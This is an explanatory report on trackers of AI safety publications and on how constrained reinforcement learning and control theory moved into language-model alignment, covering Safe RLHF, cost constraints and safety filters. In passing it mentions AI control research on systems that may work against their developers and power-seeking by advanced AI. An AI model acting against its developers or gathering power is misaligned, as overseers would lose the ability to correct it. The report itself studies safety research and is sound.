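A tracker announced on LessWrong in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

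Silva used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including these three. The table shows the years for which both studies give figures, plus the tracker's first and last years.

| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Share | Silva: safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
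| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS yet) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The two series agree well, but they are not independent. They share three conferences, use almost identical class names, and rely on language models from the same company, DeepSeek. Both rise most sharply between 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots came into wide use.

The tracker divides safety papers into 17 subdomains. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 286. None of the 17 is safe RL or robotics. The "control" subdomain has nine papers, but in alignment research the term usually refers to preventing harm from an AI system that may be working against its developers, not to control theory.

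### Where the constrained RL papers went

The tracker's safety counts include a constrained RL paper only if the language model put it in the safety class, which is defined around frontier AI and misalignment. The tracker has no separate figure for constrained RL. The best evidence of how such papers are classified comes from Silva, who compared results from similar classes with results from Roytburg and Miller's broader classes.

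Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety and that also appeared in Silva's new study, only 27% stayed in the safety class. Another 31% went to reliability, 32% to general machine learning and 10% to ethics. Silva explains that the papers in general machine learning used safety vocabulary in another sense, citing "conservative reinforcement learning" as an example. The term usually refers to agents that avoid actions whose results they cannot estimate well. This is close to safe RL, so many constrained RL papers were probably also classed as general machine learning.

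Papers that use the same mathematics can therefore fall on either side of the boundary. A paper that uses a CMDP to limit a robot arm's force would probably count as general machine learning or reliability, while one that uses a CMDP to limit a chatbot's harmful replies would probably count as alignment training. If safe RL researchers moved from robots to chatbots, both studies would count more papers as AI safety research, even if the researchers cited the same work as before.

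The lists of subdomains are also weak evidence that safe RL disappeared from AI safety. Silva's 19 safety subdomains follow the study's narrow definition of safety and come from recent research agendas, including one from Anthropic. *AI Safety for Everyone*, which began with a broad database search, found a safe RL group in papers published as late as 2023.

### Interpretability, attacks and very few people

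Silva's figures show a large change in what safety papers study. In 2020, 56% of them were about understanding models. By 2025 that share had fallen to 33%, while the share on attacks, defences, alignment training and tests of dangerous behaviour had risen from 18% to 60%. Silva links the change to the spread of large language models.

The methods in these papers also differ from those common in human-robot interaction, where research on how robots learn from people often depends on watching people use the robots. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% used automated metrics and 38% examined a model's internals. Only 1.1% included a study of people, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. The scheme Silva used to record evidence has categories for participant studies and formal proofs but none for experiments with physical machines, so any robot trials would not be distinguishable in the data.

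Shares can also make a topic seem to decline when its output hasn't fallen. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of concepts such as agency, accounted for six of 34 safety papers in 2020 (17.6%) and about eight of 1,282 in 2025 (0.6%). Silva writes that the topic almost disappeared, but its output hardly changed while the total number of safety papers grew.

### Safety research at the companies

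AI companies do much of the alignment research on language models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 categories. The categories come partly from *Concrete Problems* and from Toner and Acharya's work at CSET.

Safe RL is not one of the categories, though parts of it would fit in several:

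- Enhancing human feedback (31 papers) could include a language model trained under a limit on harm.
- Robustness (10 papers) covers systems that must behave acceptably in unfamiliar conditions, with driverless cars among the examples.
- Safety by design (2 papers) includes formal guarantees and agents that respect constraints instead of pursuing a goal as efficiently as possible.

Delaney and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning under the topic of power-seeking, because a system unsure what a person wants has a reason to ask instead of taking control. Robotics researchers helped develop the idea, but the review presents it as a way to stop advanced AI from gathering power.

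The review's selection rules make a gap more likely. Delaney and colleagues included only research relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse, and they searched titles on the preprint server for particular safety terms. A DeepMind paper on keeping a robot arm within its force limits would probably have met neither criterion. The review also covers only two and a half years, so it cannot show whether the companies' interest in safe RL had changed.

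### New researchers from outside the safety organisations

The tracker also recorded ties to safety organisations, training programmes or funders. It found them in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 (56%) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved (16%).

Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline. One paper more or less would have changed the share by 11 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 81%. Using all the earlier papers gives a more reliable comparison. The makers found ties in about 600 papers across all years. If 150 of those are from 2026, about 450 of the roughly 1,350 earlier papers had a tie, or one in three. Against that baseline, the share still fell by about half.

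The number of papers tied to the safety organisations grew 30-fold, from 5 to 150, while the number without a known tie grew from 4 to 804. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the organisations on the list. The makers estimate they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the difference.

These newcomers could have brought safe RL into alignment, but the tracker records where people worked and who paid them, not what they had studied before. It therefore can't distinguish a former robotics researcher from a machine translation specialist. The topics suggest that many came from language model research.

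### Three readings of the change

The counts fit at least three accounts of what happened to the distance between alignment and the engineering fields:

| Reading | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The fields drifted apart as alignment turned to language models | Alignment papers cite safe RL and robotics less often than before | A large change in topics, but no citation rates |
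| Alignment grew so fast that unchanged contact looks smaller | The number of links stays the same or rises while their share falls | The pattern in agent foundations, but no count for safe RL |
| Methods crossed over | Papers use one field's methods on the other's problems and cite both | Clear examples since 2023, but no estimate of how common they are |

All three could be true at once. Theorists might have stopped reading robotics papers while people who train chatbots started reading about constrained RL. The total could then rise or fall, depending on which group grew faster. The growth arithmetic from the example of the invented fields S and A also applies here, but nobody has measured how fast safe RL grew.

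### Constrained optimisation in chatbot training

The third reading is the easiest to check, because a single paper can show that a method moved from one field to another. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the CMDP to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot on people's preferences. They said that, as far as they knew, this was the first combination of safe RL and RLHF.

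Ordinary RLHF learns a single score from people's choices between replies, which is a problem when a helpful reply is also harmful. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so a person asked only to pick the better reply has to weigh helpfulness against safety.

Dai and colleagues separated the two judgements. Annotators first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The rankings trained two models. The reward model R scores helpfulness, and the cost model C gives harmful replies a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. The chatbot then learns to solve:

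$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]+d\le 0$$

Here x is a user's request, y is the chatbot's reply, and θ stands for the chatbot's adjustable numbers. The designers choose d, and a larger d means the average cost must be lower. Training uses an adjustable penalty weight λ, as in safe RL.

The weakness of limiting only an average also carried over. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. Suppose 19 replies in 20 have a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 10. The average is −0.45, which satisfies the constraint if d is 0.4, although one reply in 20 is harmful. Similarly, the robot that entered the forbidden area once in 20 runs stayed within its limit on average.

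The tests put a seven-billion-parameter model through three rounds of training, and people looked for new weaknesses before the second and third. Human judges rated the final model less harmful and more helpful than the starting model. It also balanced the two aims better than a method that fixed the penalty weight in advance.

*Safe RLHF* cites Altman for the CMDP and a paper by Chow and others for the objective. Dai and colleagues build their training method on both, so these citations are more substantial than the passing mentions common in surveys. For learning from preferences, the paper cites "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" and a 2017 paper by Sadigh and others, almost certainly a robotics paper that Dragan co-wrote. This one article therefore draws on constrained RL, alignment and human-robot interaction.

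But this link between safe RL and alignment also depended on a researcher who works in both fields. Yaodong Yang co-wrote the paper as well as surveys of each field. Dai and colleagues presented the final version at ICLR in 2024, so it is among the conference papers in the tracker, most likely under alignment training.

### The papers that followed

Other researchers also treated chatbot training as a CMDP, as in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). For Dai and colleagues' method of adjusting λ, the paper cites a 2019 paper by Ray and others, almost certainly the Safety Gym paper that Amodei co-wrote. This safe RL method therefore had a link to alignment before Dai and colleagues used it.

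*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness of *Safe RLHF*, which gives no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to meet its limit. The later method requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists two more methods that build on *Safe RLHF*. One constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and the other, SafeDPO, replaces reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) cites both Altman and Chow, as *Safe RLHF* does.

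Safe exploration returned in November 2026 with *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some RLHF methods make small random changes to a model, ask people to judge the altered versions, and use the judgments to improve it. An altered version may break the limit on harm even if the finished model does not, so the paper requires every version that runs during training to satisfy all the constraints. It notes that constrained RL researchers had studied safe exploration with interior-point methods, which keep each step inside the permitted region, and it cites "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" and *Safe RLHF*.

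This is safe exploration, the fourth of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, applied to a chatbot instead of a cleaning robot. In 2020, Juric and colleagues counted safe exploration and value alignment as separate topics, but this paper covers both.

### Control theory for language models

Control researchers have also begun to write about generative AI. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing to act is not always safe. If a language model is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, doing nothing may cause a crash.

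Their alternative is a safety filter. It relies on a function ℓ that measures the distance from failure, such as the gap between the car and the nearest obstacle, or between a shopping budget and the total in the cart. The filter estimates the best outcome still available:

$$V(z_0)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The starting point z₀ is the model's internal summary of the situation, π is any policy it might follow from there, and sₜ is the state of the world at time t. For each policy, the formula computes the closest the system ever comes to failure, then selects the policy that keeps this distance largest. If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure. The filter replaces the model's next action with a safer one only when that action would make failure unavoidable.

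Pandya and colleagues trained the filter with reinforcement learning and tested it in simulation. Their small model reached the goal safely in 77% of driving runs, compared with 40% for GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting and 85% for a filter with access to the simulation's true state. The small model overestimated its ability to recover from dangerous actions. In a shopping test, it stayed within a $50 budget from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o.

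The paper's alignment citations are in its opening paragraphs, where Pandya and colleagues introduce AI safety by citing Google DeepMind's paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence and the Singapore Consensus, an international list of AI safety research priorities. For the filter itself, they rely mainly on control theory and earlier work on safety in reinforcement learning. They also discuss the SIA Lab's method for steering language models. Fisac and Bajcsy are among the authors, so this link again comes from people already known to work in both areas.

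*BarrierSteer* (2026) transfers control barrier functions to language models more directly. The state is the list of numbers inside the model as it generates text, rather than a robot's position. A trained classifier identifies which states are safe, as h does for the robot near the wall, and small corrections keep the model in those states.

However, not all control research on language models is about alignment. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey for control engineers, covers systems in which a language model issues commands to a machine and barrier functions check them before the machine acts. The survey treats the model as one more unreliable component and compares it with older methods of learning control. The number of papers on both control and language models could therefore rise without bringing control engineers and alignment researchers any closer together.

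### How far the data go

Alignment papers from 2025 and 2026 cite Altman's work on constrained decision processes, and control papers from those years cite DeepMind's work on advanced AI.

These examples show that methods crossed between the two fields, which makes the third reading the best supported. Such crossing may still be rare, because a search for papers that combine the fields would find them even if there were few, and several of these examples come from a few groups that already had experience in both.

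The evidence for drift is weaker. Silva measured how the subjects of safety papers changed, not how often those papers cite safe RL or robotics. The turn to language models also does not necessarily separate the fields, since *Safe RLHF* and its successors apply constrained RL to these models. Dilution is plausible because alignment grew so quickly, but testing it would require counts of the links between the fields for at least two different years, and no such counts appear to exist.

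Robot safety has the least data. Neither conference study covers a robotics conference, and Juric and colleagues did not search for robotics. Most of the borrowing between fields since 2023 has taken mathematics from safe RL and control into software, so it is unclear whether people who build robots read more alignment research now than they did in 2020.
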